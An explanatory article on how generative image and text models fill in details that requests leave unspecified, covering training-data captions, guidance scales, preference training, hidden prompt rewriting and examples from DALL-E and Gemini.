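# How generative models fill in what a request leaves out, and whom the defaults serve

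## What a request leaves open and what a default is

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request, usually a few typed words. The request almost never specifies everything the output must contain, so the model fills in the rest, using some details far more often than others. Researchers study these patterns because they affect who appears in a picture and whose laws an answer describes.

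The request "a doctor", typed into an image generator, leaves open the doctor's sex, age, skin tone, clothing and expression, whether a patient is in the room, where the light comes from, and whether the result is a photograph or a cartoon. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), an audit of the countries that chatbots assume, discusses the request "unemployment insurance and its coverage", typed into a chatbot. This request names no country, and without one nobody can work out who qualifies, how much they receive or for how long. It also leaves open whether the person asking has just lost a job or is writing a school essay.

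An attribute is a property of the output that can take several values, such as the doctor's sex or the country whose law an answer describes. A request is underspecified when it leaves open an attribute that the output must settle or that changes what a good answer is. The second condition covers cases like the insurance question, where a chatbot can write about unemployment insurance without naming a country, but a worker in Germany needs the German rules.

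Nearly every request is underspecified by this definition, through no fault of the person who writes it. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a scene contains. Most of these omissions are harmless, since few people care about details such as the colour of the doctor's pen.

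### Ambiguity and vagueness

Underspecification differs from ambiguity, in which one wording has several distinct meanings. "The man picked up the bat", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, could refer to a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, so a picture of it could show the wrong one. "A doctor", when it refers to a physician, has a single meaning that covers both women and men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) makes the same point with another example. If someone says they are visiting an aunt, the word "aunt" is clear even though it doesn't specify whether she is their mother's sister or their father's.

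A vague word, by contrast, has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Tall" in "a tall doctor" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest.

The distinction affects what could count as a right answer. Someone who writes an ambiguous request usually has one of its meanings in mind, and a model can answer correctly by guessing that meaning. Someone who types "a doctor" may have no particular sex or skin tone in mind. In that case, there is no intended sex or skin tone for the image model to guess, but it still has to draw someone.

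Research papers use "ambiguity" and "underspecification" in different ways. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for both ambiguity and vagueness. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts words with several meanings as one kind of underspecification. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks for software agents, uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack information the task needs to succeed. The broader sense of the word also includes the many gaps that a model can fill without anyone noticing.

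### Defaults and default distributions

A default is what a system supplies for an attribute that the request leaves open. If the same request runs many times, different values may appear, and the default distribution is how often each of them does:

P(attribute = value | request)

The expression is the probability that the attribute takes a certain value, given the request. To estimate it, a researcher runs the request repeatedly, labels each output and calculates the share that have that value. If 90 of 100 pictures for "a doctor" show men, the estimate of P(sex = male | "a doctor") is 0.9. The request here includes everything the model receives, including the language of the question, which can change which country a chatbot assumes.

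In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) define what they call semantic defaults this way. They give the example of two image models that both produce plausible cars from the same prompt but favour different colours. The difference appears only across many cars. When the researchers added a colour to the prompt, the gap between the paired models shrank by 74 to 90 percent in five comparisons. This is consistent with the gap coming from what the prompt had left open.

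One output cannot reveal a default distribution. Suppose generator A draws a man for 95 of every 100 requests for a doctor, and generator B for 50 of every 100. A single picture of a man has a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.5 under B, so it is less than twice as likely under A. Ten pictures that all show men have a probability of about 0.6 under A (0.95^10) and about 0.001 under B, so they are roughly 600 times as likely under A. A user who sees one male doctor learns very little about the system and has no reason to call the picture a mistake.

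### How models produce an output

Text and image models both work by sampling, or drawing at random according to probabilities. A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so naming an American agency in the first sentence can lead the model to base the rest of the answer on American law.

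Operators can adjust how a model draws each token. A low "temperature" makes likely tokens even more likely, and a "top-p" setting restricts the draw to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Wang and Suresh set the temperature to 0.1 and top-p to 0.9, which leaves little randomness.

Many image generators use diffusion, while others build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. In training, a diffusion network receives pictures to which a program has added random noise, and it learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the words of the request. A different starting noise gives a different picture from the same words. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that, when the request is "a photo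 of flowers", the model has to arrive at a colour, a shape and a background from the random noise and the patterns of its training data. They call the results implicit decisions, which does not mean that the model weighed the alternatives.

Unrequested details take shape at different times. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained language models to answer questions about a finished picture from the internal state of an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. The language models' accuracy stayed about the same across these steps for details that the prompt stated, but tended to rise for unstated ones, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". They could already answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well at step 6, and became much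 more accurate on clothing, hair and colours later. A doctor's position in the frame therefore probably settles before the colour of the coat, although a detail may be present before this method can read it.

### Marked and unmarked categories

Linguists have long called the default form of a word "unmarked" and a form that departs from it "marked." In English, the plural "doctors" is marked because it adds an -s to the unmarked singular. *Marked Personas* (2023) recounts how the linguist Linda Waugh extended the idea to social categories in 1982. Waugh observed that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender, and that American texts often mention a person's race when the person is not white but typically omit it when the person is white.

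"Doctor" and "woman doctor" follow this pattern, in which speakers name the marked category and leave the unmarked one unsaid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Language*, most feminist philosophers of language object to the similar phrase "lady doctor" because it seems to rest on the idea that doctors are normally men.

If a generator's default follows the unmarked category, a person who wants a male doctor can type "a doctor", while a person who wants a female doctor has to know to add a word. But markedness describes how people speak, and a model's defaults need not match it. If a generator drew women for half of all requests for a doctor, "woman doctor" would still be as marked in English as it was before.

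### Possible responses to an open attribute

A system can deal with an open attribute in five ways.

| Response | "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" | "A doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks which country the user means | Asks what the doctor should look like |
| State an assumption | Describes American rules and warns that they apply only in the United States | Draws one doctor and lists the details it added |
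| Cover several values | Compares the rules of several countries | Returns a set of pictures of different people |
| Stay general | Explains what such insurance is for and that the rules vary | Draws a stick figure, or a doctor seen from behind |
| Choose silently | Describes American rules as though they applied to everyone | Draws one doctor without comment |

A silent choice is the quickest of these options and is acceptable for the colour of a pen. For the insurance question, users must discover for themselves that the answer concerns another country, and those who know little about the institutions involved are the least likely to do so. However, Wang and Suresh warn that frequent requests for clarification slow the conversation and may burden newcomers who do not know the official terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read.

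Stating an assumption takes only a sentence, but it can change how an answer is scored even when the facts stay the same. *WildSEEK* (2026) evaluates how language models answer people looking for information. When a question gives no sign of the country, an answer that presents American rules as standard fails unless it says prominently that they are American or prompts the user to check local rules.

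Hutchinson and colleagues name two strategies for handling ambiguous image requests. "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" means returning a set of varied pictures, and "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out" means returning a picture that is as unspecific as the words. They expect the varied set to be more workable in products that can return several pictures, because it is so hard to make a picture as unspecific as words.

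### Why a picture can rarely stay general

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, used a cup of coffee to explain the difficulty. The statement "The cup has coffee in it" conveys that fact and nothing more specific about the cup. A photograph cannot convey the fact alone, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the size, shape and colour of the cup. Similarly, a person can say that two objects differ in size without saying which is larger, but cannot draw them without showing which is larger.

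George Berkeley made a related observation about mental images in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* in 1710. Any man he imagined had to be "a white, or a black, or a tawny" one, and tall, short or of middle height. A colour portrait of a doctor has the same constraint because the pixels of the cheek must have some colour. Techniques such as blur, a turned head or a stick figure avoid this by withholding the face, which is no use to somebody who wanted a portrait. The stick-figure style is also a detail that nobody requested.

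Text can leave such details out much more easily. "The doctor examined the patient" does not specify either person's sex or skin tone, and English grammar does not require it to, although a longer story soon needs pronouns and names. Language models can apparently preserve this generality in their internal processing. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) examined models trained on text with artificially increased ambiguity or underspecification. The models settled on one reading of words with several meanings, but did not narrow words with a broad meaning.

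Usefulness limits how general a text can be. A general account of unemployment insurance can be entirely accurate and still not tell a laid-off worker what to claim.

### Whether unrequested details are hallucinations

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, use a harsher word, "hallucination", for what image models add. In research on language models, the word refers to content that comes from the model's prior knowledge or biases instead of the input. Existing tests of image models mostly check whether the requested items appear. Kasaei and Rohban want tests of what appears beyond the request as well, and they divide the additions into objects, attributes and relations. If a prompt contains an object with no explicit attributes, and the image includes an attribute that the prompt does not imply, they count that attribute as a hallucination.

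The proposal describes a real effect. In its examples, "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, tiered, white one. A test that checks only for a doctor or a cake gives all of these pictures full marks.

As a definition, though, it is too broad. The words "a doctor" imply no particular skin tone, visible age or nose shape, so any that appear in the picture count as hallucinations. Every picture of a visible doctor therefore contains hallucinations, whether the generator draws only men or draws women and men equally often. The definition applies to one picture at a time, so it cannot distinguish these two generators, even though the difference between them is what makes the example troubling. The complaint depends on the words "consistently" and "always", which describe a distribution over many pictures.

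The case for the word is stronger with objects. A model that adds oranges to a bowl of apples could have left them out, but it has to give the apples some colour. Even so, a request can imply objects it doesn't name, as "a monkey cutting a cake", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, implies something to cut with. Kasaei and Rohban themselves describe unrequested relations, such as a leash between a man and a dog, as "not errors per se".

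"Hallucination" also suggests falsehood, but the doctor in the picture is not a real person whom the image could misrepresent. Similarly, a chatbot that answers a German worker's insurance question with a correct account of American unemployment insurance has supplied a default that does not fit. Both the harm and the remedy differ from those of a made-up fact.

### Who a default can affect

Suppose a hospital's press officer needs a picture for a leaflet and types "a doctor" into a design app that runs on another company's image model. The press officer is the requester, who has to notice an unwanted default and spend time correcting it. The people depicted are doctors in general, as well as the groups that the pictured doctor does or does not appear to belong to. They took no part in the exchange. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that stereotyped pictures can cause offence and harm, particularly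 to marginalised groups.

The patients who read the leaflet are the audience. They see the picture but not the request, so they cannot tell which details somebody asked for and which the model filled in. In other cases the requester is also the audience, as when a worker asks a chatbot about unemployment insurance and then acts on the answer.

The business that deploys the model, here the maker of the design app, puts its name to the results and can change the defaults without meaning to. Yin and colleagues examined 14 pairs, each with an image model and a faster model that might replace it. The differences in colour distribution, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.054 to 0.303 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Two of the faster models produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while another produced more grey objects and fewer in warm colours.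 A company that switched to a faster model to save computing costs could change what its customers get even if each picture still looked fine.

The developer that trains the model makes decisions about data and tuning that affect every product other companies build on it, including products whose users the developer never hears from.

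## How training and sampling determine what a model fills in

A model's defaults come from several stages of its development and use. Developers collect pictures or text, train a network on them and often tune it towards outputs that people prefer. When someone makes a request, a language model rewrites it first in some products, and the sampling settings then influence which possible output appears. An imbalance can enter or grow at any of these stages.

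### Training data and captions

Several well-known image models learned from LAION, a family of datasets of captioned pictures from the web. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label about 200 million people in one of these datasets. About 42 percent appeared to be men and 35 percent women, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28 percent appeared to be white, roughly four times the share who appeared to be Black, the next largest group. The software could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the people.

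They then tested how well the training data predict what a model generates. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in training pictures whose captions contained the word with the share in pictures that two early versions of Stable Diffusion generated for it. A straight line accounted for about 64 percent of the variation between words, so the data predict fairly well which words lead to more pictures of women. The fit does not show whether the models exaggerate imbalances in the data, because a model that moved every share further from one half could still follow a steeper straight line.

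Captions complicate the comparison because people who write them tend to leave out what seems obvious and mention what seems unusual, as speakers do when they say "woman doctor". Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined LAION captions for 62 occupations. The captions stated the person's sex for 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones.

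This affects the default because a model learns which pictures go with which words. Suppose 100 pictures of mechanics show 80 men and 20 women. At the rates above, 56 of the men and about 6 of the women have captions that don't mention their sex. Women make up 20 percent of the pictures, but only about 10 percent of those with captions like "a mechanic". A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would draw a woman for about 10 percent of requests for "a mechanic".

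The model learns a conditional distribution, which is the probability of each kind of picture given the words that accompany it. Seshadri and colleagues report that women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures, but 40 percent where the caption mentioned sex and 10 percent where it did not. When the prompt was just "engineer", Stable Diffusion drew women 10 percent of the time.

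The same kind of omission can occur in text. An American newspaper explaining unemployment insurance to American readers has little reason to name the country.

### Whether models amplify imbalances

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) states that image models "typically exaggerate" the demographic skew of their training data. This is hard to establish because the result depends on which training pictures are used for comparison. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in all the training pictures but 10 percent of those the model generated. The model's share was no different from the share in training pictures whose captions resembled the prompt.

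Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification as the additional distance from an even split:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For the engineers, the result is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points if T covers all training pictures, and 0 if T covers only those whose captions omit the person's sex. The researchers generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, and repeated the comparison with increasingly similar captions.

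| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not mention sex | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, reused as prompts | 0.68 |

Wording matters partly because the people a word describes in training captions can differ from the people the model draws for it. Training captions containing "president" were often about heads of companies or associations, but the model tended to draw heads of state.

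The last figure in the table makes the model look more faithful than it is. Many of the reused captions stated the person's sex, and the model followed them 98 percent of the time. For captions that left sex open, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also depended on the prompt. With captions that met both conditions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" them. Mismatched captions therefore explain much, but not all, of the apparent amplification.

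Other studies compare generated pictures with the real workforce. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a comparison cannot show whether a model has amplified the bias in its training data or merely copied it.

The answer matters to a developer who wants to change the default, but it makes no difference to a user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. If the developer adds pictures of women captioned "female engineer", the model may learn to draw women for that phrase and still draw men for "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the requests people type.

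### Guidance

A model that has learned its data faithfully can still produce a different distribution because of how it samples. Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. During training, the developer blanks out some of the captions, so the network learns to work both with and without a prompt. During generation, the network makes two predictions at each step, and the generator combines them:

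guided prediction = blank prediction + w × (prompted prediction − blank prediction)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the generator ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Above 1, it moves past the prompted prediction, away from the blank one. Some papers, including *How I Met Your Bias*, number the scale so that 0 means no guidance.

In theory, the pictures then follow a tilted distribution:

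p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

x is a picture, c is the prompt, and p(x) and p(x | c) are the picture's probabilities without and with the prompt. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The ratio in square brackets is above 1 for pictures that the prompt makes more likely and below 1 for those it makes less likely. Raising the ratio to a power greater than 1 widens the gap between the two groups.

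Suppose that 70 percent of the training pictures for "doctor" show men, that the model has learned this share, and that the pictures it makes without a prompt are evenly split between men and women. The prompt multiplies the probability of a man by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and that of a woman by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Setting w = 3 cubes these factors, giving 1.4³ = 2.744 and 0.6³ = 0.216. With the same data and network, the odds of a man rise from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 2.744/0.216 = 12.7, so about 93 percent of the pictures show men.

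This calculation is idealised because it assumes that the prompt affects all pictures of men equally and all pictures of women equally. Real samplers also only approximate the tilted distribution, because they combine the two predictions step by step on noisy pictures. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish between the target distribution of guidance and the one that a generator produces.

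Kim and colleagues measured the real effect by generating pictures for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With a version of FLUX.2, a recent image model, the share of women in an occupation's pictures varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between scales of 1 and 5. The pictures usually became more skewed as the scale rose. They also tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers' methods had adjusted to produce more even shares at one guidance scale. When they changed the scale, the average share of women varied by 13.2 points with one method and 19.3 with another.

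The result also depends on the split a model produces without a prompt. Kim and colleagues estimate that, when the prompt is blank, FLUX.2 draws women about 63 percent of the time and Stable Diffusion 3 about 61 percent. Suppose a model draws women 61 percent of the time without a prompt but has learned an even split for "a journalist", which it produces at w = 1. The prompt raises the share of men from 39 to 50 percent, and guidance exaggerates that change. At w = 3, the formula gives about 71 percent men.

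This could help explain why image models overrepresent men in male-dominated jobs more often than they overrepresent women in female-dominated ones. With FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the majority's share in 96 percent of the tests for occupations where most American workers are men, but in only 40 percent where most are women. When the researchers shifted the blank prompt towards men, the gap in effect size between the two groups of occupations narrowed from 8.2 to 4.7 points. In Stable Diffusion 3, it almost disappeared.

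Experiments with simpler models avoid the problem of mismatched captions, because these models receive the same fixed labels, such as the digit to draw, in training and in generation. Roos and colleagues trained such models on data with known imbalances, for example digits that usually appeared on a particular background colour. Even without mismatched captions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data at high guidance scales. At low scales with few denoising steps, they reduced it.

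The number of denoising steps had an effect even in a full-sized model. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men from Stable Diffusion 2.1 rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent as the number of steps increased, so women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. A score for image quality levelled off early, so many of the additional steps made the pictures less varied without improving the score. Roos and colleagues suspect that using few steps makes the calculations rougher, which pushes some pictures towards less common results.

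Temperature has a similar effect on text, because it raises the odds of one token over another to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. Suppose a chatbot's next word determines whether its answer concerns the United States or another country, and the American option has a probability of 70 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the temperature Wang and Suresh used in their audit of chatbots, its probability would exceed 99.9 percent.

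### How unstated details form inside the network

Researchers have also looked for where in the network unstated details take shape. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, cross-attention layers bring in the words of the prompt, while self-attention layers let different parts of the picture influence one another. Zaleska and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and labelled the people in them. They trained simple classifiers to predict those labels from each layer's state while the picture was still forming. The predictions were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers.

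A classifier can detect a detail in a layer that plays no part in producing it, so the researchers also altered the network. Adjusting two to four self-attention layers reduced the distance from their reference distribution for sex from 0.564 to 0.087, where 0 is an exact match. The distance for race fell less, from 0.558 to 0.266. Unstated details seem to depend heavily on layers that do not handle the prompt directly, so a correction that changes only how the network processes the prompt could miss part of the cause.

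Yamamoto and colleagues trained language models to read the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and their results show how early this information is present. At step 6 of 28, the language models correctly answered 66.6 percent of questions about details that the prompt had left open. A vision model given the network's best estimate of the finished picture at that step answered 43.5 percent correctly. Without access to the internal state, the language models still scored 35.9 percent by guessing from the question alone, but their advantage over the vision model came from information that was not yet easy to see in the estimated picture.

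Yamamoto and colleagues also used the method to change pictures. They adjusted the network until its internal state at step 6 led the language model to give a desired answer, such as that it was raining. The prompts did not specify the weather or any of the seven other properties the researchers tried. Under a tight limit on how much else could change, the finished pictures showed the desired property 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for an established method. The results come from a single image model. Other AI models judged the answers and pictures, and people did not check those judgments.

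### Requests the model cannot interpret

A specific request can still give a model almost no usable information if the model does not recognise the words. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draws in such cases. They wrote 130 short prompts, including invented names, misspellings, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Among the 520 resulting pictures, they identified ten images that recurred, with small variations, for unrelated prompts. One shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The Tagalog words for child, dog and fire produced overlapping sets of these images.

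The guidance formula suggests why this might happen. If the prompt means nothing to the model, p(x | c) is about equal to p(x), and the ratio in square brackets is close to 1 for every picture. Raising that ratio to a higher power changes little, so the generator produces roughly what it would draw without a prompt. This is only a rough account of Midjourney, whose workings are not public, and even a nonsense word may contain pieces that the model associates with something.

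Part of the similarity arose because Simonen and colleagues started every picture from the same random seed, which fixes the initial noise. When they used different seeds with one prompt, the results shared some motifs but no longer looked like versions of a single image. The effect also weakened in longer prompts, where words the model recognised tended to determine the picture.

To see whether default images occur in ordinary use, the researchers examined 757,728 Midjourney pictures that users had made with prompts of 25 characters or fewer. They found that just under 5 percent of the pictures fell into groups that looked similar even though their prompts had little in common. The share is probably different for longer prompts. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared, which is unsurprising because most users' pictures start from random seeds.

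Default images can poorly match what people wanted. In a survey of 48 people, a picture that fitted its prompt averaged 4.6 out of 7 for satisfaction, and a default image averaged 2.4. But a picture made with a nonsense word in place of "raven" scored 4.9, apparently because it still looked as if a raven could be there. So users may not notice when the model ignores part of their request. A Finnish speaker who types "hevonen" asks for a horse as clearly as an English speaker who types "horse", but may get an unrelated picture.

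### What a model does and what it can do

A model with a narrow default may still be able to produce other things. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures default variety and ability separately. Its Does-It measure captures how varied the pictures are when the prompt leaves an attribute open, and its Can-It measure captures whether the model produces a particular value of that attribute on request. LDM2.1, an older image model, drew refrigerators in a narrow range of colours for generic prompts but produced other colours when the prompt named them.

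The benchmark covers 30 kinds of everyday object and leaves out people. A language model removed visual details from ordinary captions to create 930 generic prompts, then added single details back to create 14,641 specific ones. To score the pictures, a vision model estimates the probability that the answer to a question such as "Does this figure show a red refrigerator?" is yes. The score for red is its average probability minus the average for all the other colours:

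S(red) = average for red − average for the other colours

A score near 0 means that red appears about as often as the other colours. The Does-It measure is 1 minus the average absolute value of these scores, so an even spread gives a result close to 1. The Can-It measure is the average score of the requested value in pictures from the specific prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Guidance scale | Does-It | Can-It |
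|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger models follow instructions better but have less varied defaults. The evidence that size is the cause is weak, because the four models also differ in design and training, and the largest is not the best at following instructions. The guidance results are more convincing because they come from a single model. As the guidance scale rose from 2 to 7.5, Flow-Int became better at producing what the prompt specified and less varied in what the prompt left open.

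The researchers also traced defaults to the training data. They used a version of Flow-Int whose training pictures they knew, and scored those pictures the same way as the generated ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were common and wooden bowls were rare in both sets of pictures. The same vision model scored both sets, so any consistent mistakes it made could have raised the correlation.

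Birds were an exception, because generic prompts mostly produced perched birds even though flying birds were fairly common in the training pictures. The researchers conclude that adding more pictures of a neglected value may not be enough to change a default. The cause could be what captions leave out, although they did not test this. If people usually write "flying" when a bird is in flight but leave out "perched" when it is not, the model will learn to associate "bird" alone with perched birds.

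Users cannot always get a value by asking for it, even when a model produces it by default. Flow-Int produced full refrigerators for generic prompts but struggled when the prompt asked for a full one, and LDM3.5L had the same difficulty with birds whose wings were closed. The models also put pillows and blankets on beds when the prompt asked for a bed without them.

### Preference training

Many developers give a model further training after it has learned from its original data. In a common form of preference training, people compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they like better. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score, and then tunes the generator to produce outputs with higher scores. A penalty discourages the generator from moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is another tilted distribution:

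p_new(x | c) ∝ p_old(x | c) exp(r(x, c) / β)

The reward for output x is r(x, c), and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β gives the rewards more influence.

Suppose a model draws white refrigerators 70 percent of the time, and raters choose the white one in 62 percent of comparisons between a white and a coloured refrigerator. In the standard model of such choices, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5. If β is 0.25, training on this reward multiplies the odds of a white refrigerator by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 2.33 to about 17, which makes nearly 95 percent of the refrigerators white, even though raters chose the coloured one in 38 percent of comparisons.

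The raters in this example could not have rewarded variety, because they judged one pair of outputs at a time and variety exists only across many outputs. If they had liked both colours equally, the share would have stayed at 70 percent under the formula.

The formula explains how preference training can narrow a model's outputs, but not how much it has done so in a particular model. Teotia and colleagues write that optimising for human preference alone has left leading image models with limited diversity. They did not compare the same model before and after preference training, so their experiments do not isolate this cause.

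Stable Diffusion's developers trained version 1.5 for longer than version 1.4 on pictures selected for their quality. Seshadri and colleagues found slightly less amplification in version 1.5 (12.07 points) than in version 1.4 (12.57 points). Training on attractive pictures differs from training on people's choices between outputs, and the comparison covers only the sex of the people drawn, but it suggests that tuning a model for quality need not make every default narrower.

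The same formula applies to chatbots. If raters tend to prefer a direct answer based on one country's rules over an answer that explains how the rules vary, preference training will make the direct answer more common, including for users in other countries.

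## How hidden prompt rewriting fills in details

In many image products, a language model first rewrites the user's request as a longer description, which the image model then uses to generate the picture. This step, called prompt revision, fills in many details the user left out.

The language model follows a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that users usually cannot see. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, includes the instructions they gave to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model is told to write detailed descriptions of 15 to 80 words and is given examples. In one, the request is "a man holding a sword", with no skin tone, hair or setting. The rewrite describes a pale figure with long white hair who stands in a dark forest and holds up a glowing blue blade.

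Betker and colleagues expanded prompts for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image model, because models trained on long captions tend to do worse with short prompts. Web captions leave out details, so the researchers trained a captioning model to describe pictures at length, and its captions made up 95 percent of those used to train DALL-E 3. Expansion also helps a system draw what people did ask for. In one test, a vision model checked DALL-E 3's pictures against the original prompts and marked 70.4 percent as correct without expansion and 81.0 percent with it.

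With this extra step, the default distribution depends on both models:

P(value | request) = Σ P(rewrite | request) × P(value | rewrite)

The sum covers every rewrite the language model might produce. Suppose it rewrites "an engineer" 100 times, and 50 rewrites specify a woman, 30 specify a man and 20 leave the sex open. Suppose the image model follows a stated sex 98 percent of the time, and draws a woman for 10 percent of prompts that leave it open. The share of women is then (0.5 × 0.98) + (0.3 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.516, or about 52 percent. A researcher who gave "an engineer" directly to the image model would report 10 percent.

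### What users and developers can see

Developers use these systems through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that companies often show revised prompts through their APIs but not on their websites, and that ordinary users typically cannot turn revision off. Developers have more control, though how much varies.

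| System | Can developers read the rewrite? | Can developers control it? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure, retired in March 2026 | Yes | No |
| Imagen 4 on Google Cloud | Only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words | Yes, they can switch it off |
| GPT-Image-1.5 from OpenAI | Yes | Partly, by choosing the language model |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* and the second from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Researchers can also lose access to revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to study the image generator of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but around March 2026 its API began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

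In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation, the request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. Someone who saw only the picture would not know about either change.

Rewrites also vary between runs. In Google Cloud's example, one request for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes produces two descriptions, one with a tuxedo and the other with a black jacket. A single rewrite, like a single picture, is therefore weak evidence of what the system usually does.

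Some models that anyone can download come with similar instructions. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reproduces the default system prompts of three of them and shows neutral prompts before and after expansion. One expanded prompt includes a sentence that begins "He wears a worn leather jacket", so the language model had made the person a man before the image model ran.

### Changes to DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

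Developers have also used this stage to change defaults on purpose. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately when a prompt, such as "firefighter", describes a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level" but did not explain how it worked, so it may or may not have involved rewriting prompts.

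In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Users noticed more variety, but the pictures could still have shown groups in very different proportions from the world's population.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that its rewritten prompts described a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified what they should look like.

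OpenAI scored several designs on how closely they produced the behaviour it wanted, though the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The tuned instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without this step because of its effect on speed and user experience. The default was therefore a compromise between those concerns and the behaviour the company wanted.

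The rewrites sometimes added people where none belonged. A scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. Small additions could also change other parts of an image, as when OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park and the blurred scenery behind him changed too. OpenAI conceded that its approach could alter a prompt's meaning, and that the resulting mix of people might not match any particular culture or region.

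### The Gemini episode

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people about three weeks later. Users had posted pictures on X that showed a Black woman as a founding father of the United States, and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. The Associated Press (2024) could not verify which prompts had produced the pictures.

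Journalists at The Verge got similar results. Robertson reported in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a colleague's request for a German soldier from 1943 produced what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. A request for a US senator from the 1800s produced women who appeared to be Black and Native American, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. A request for "the Founding Fathers", however, returned almost only white men.

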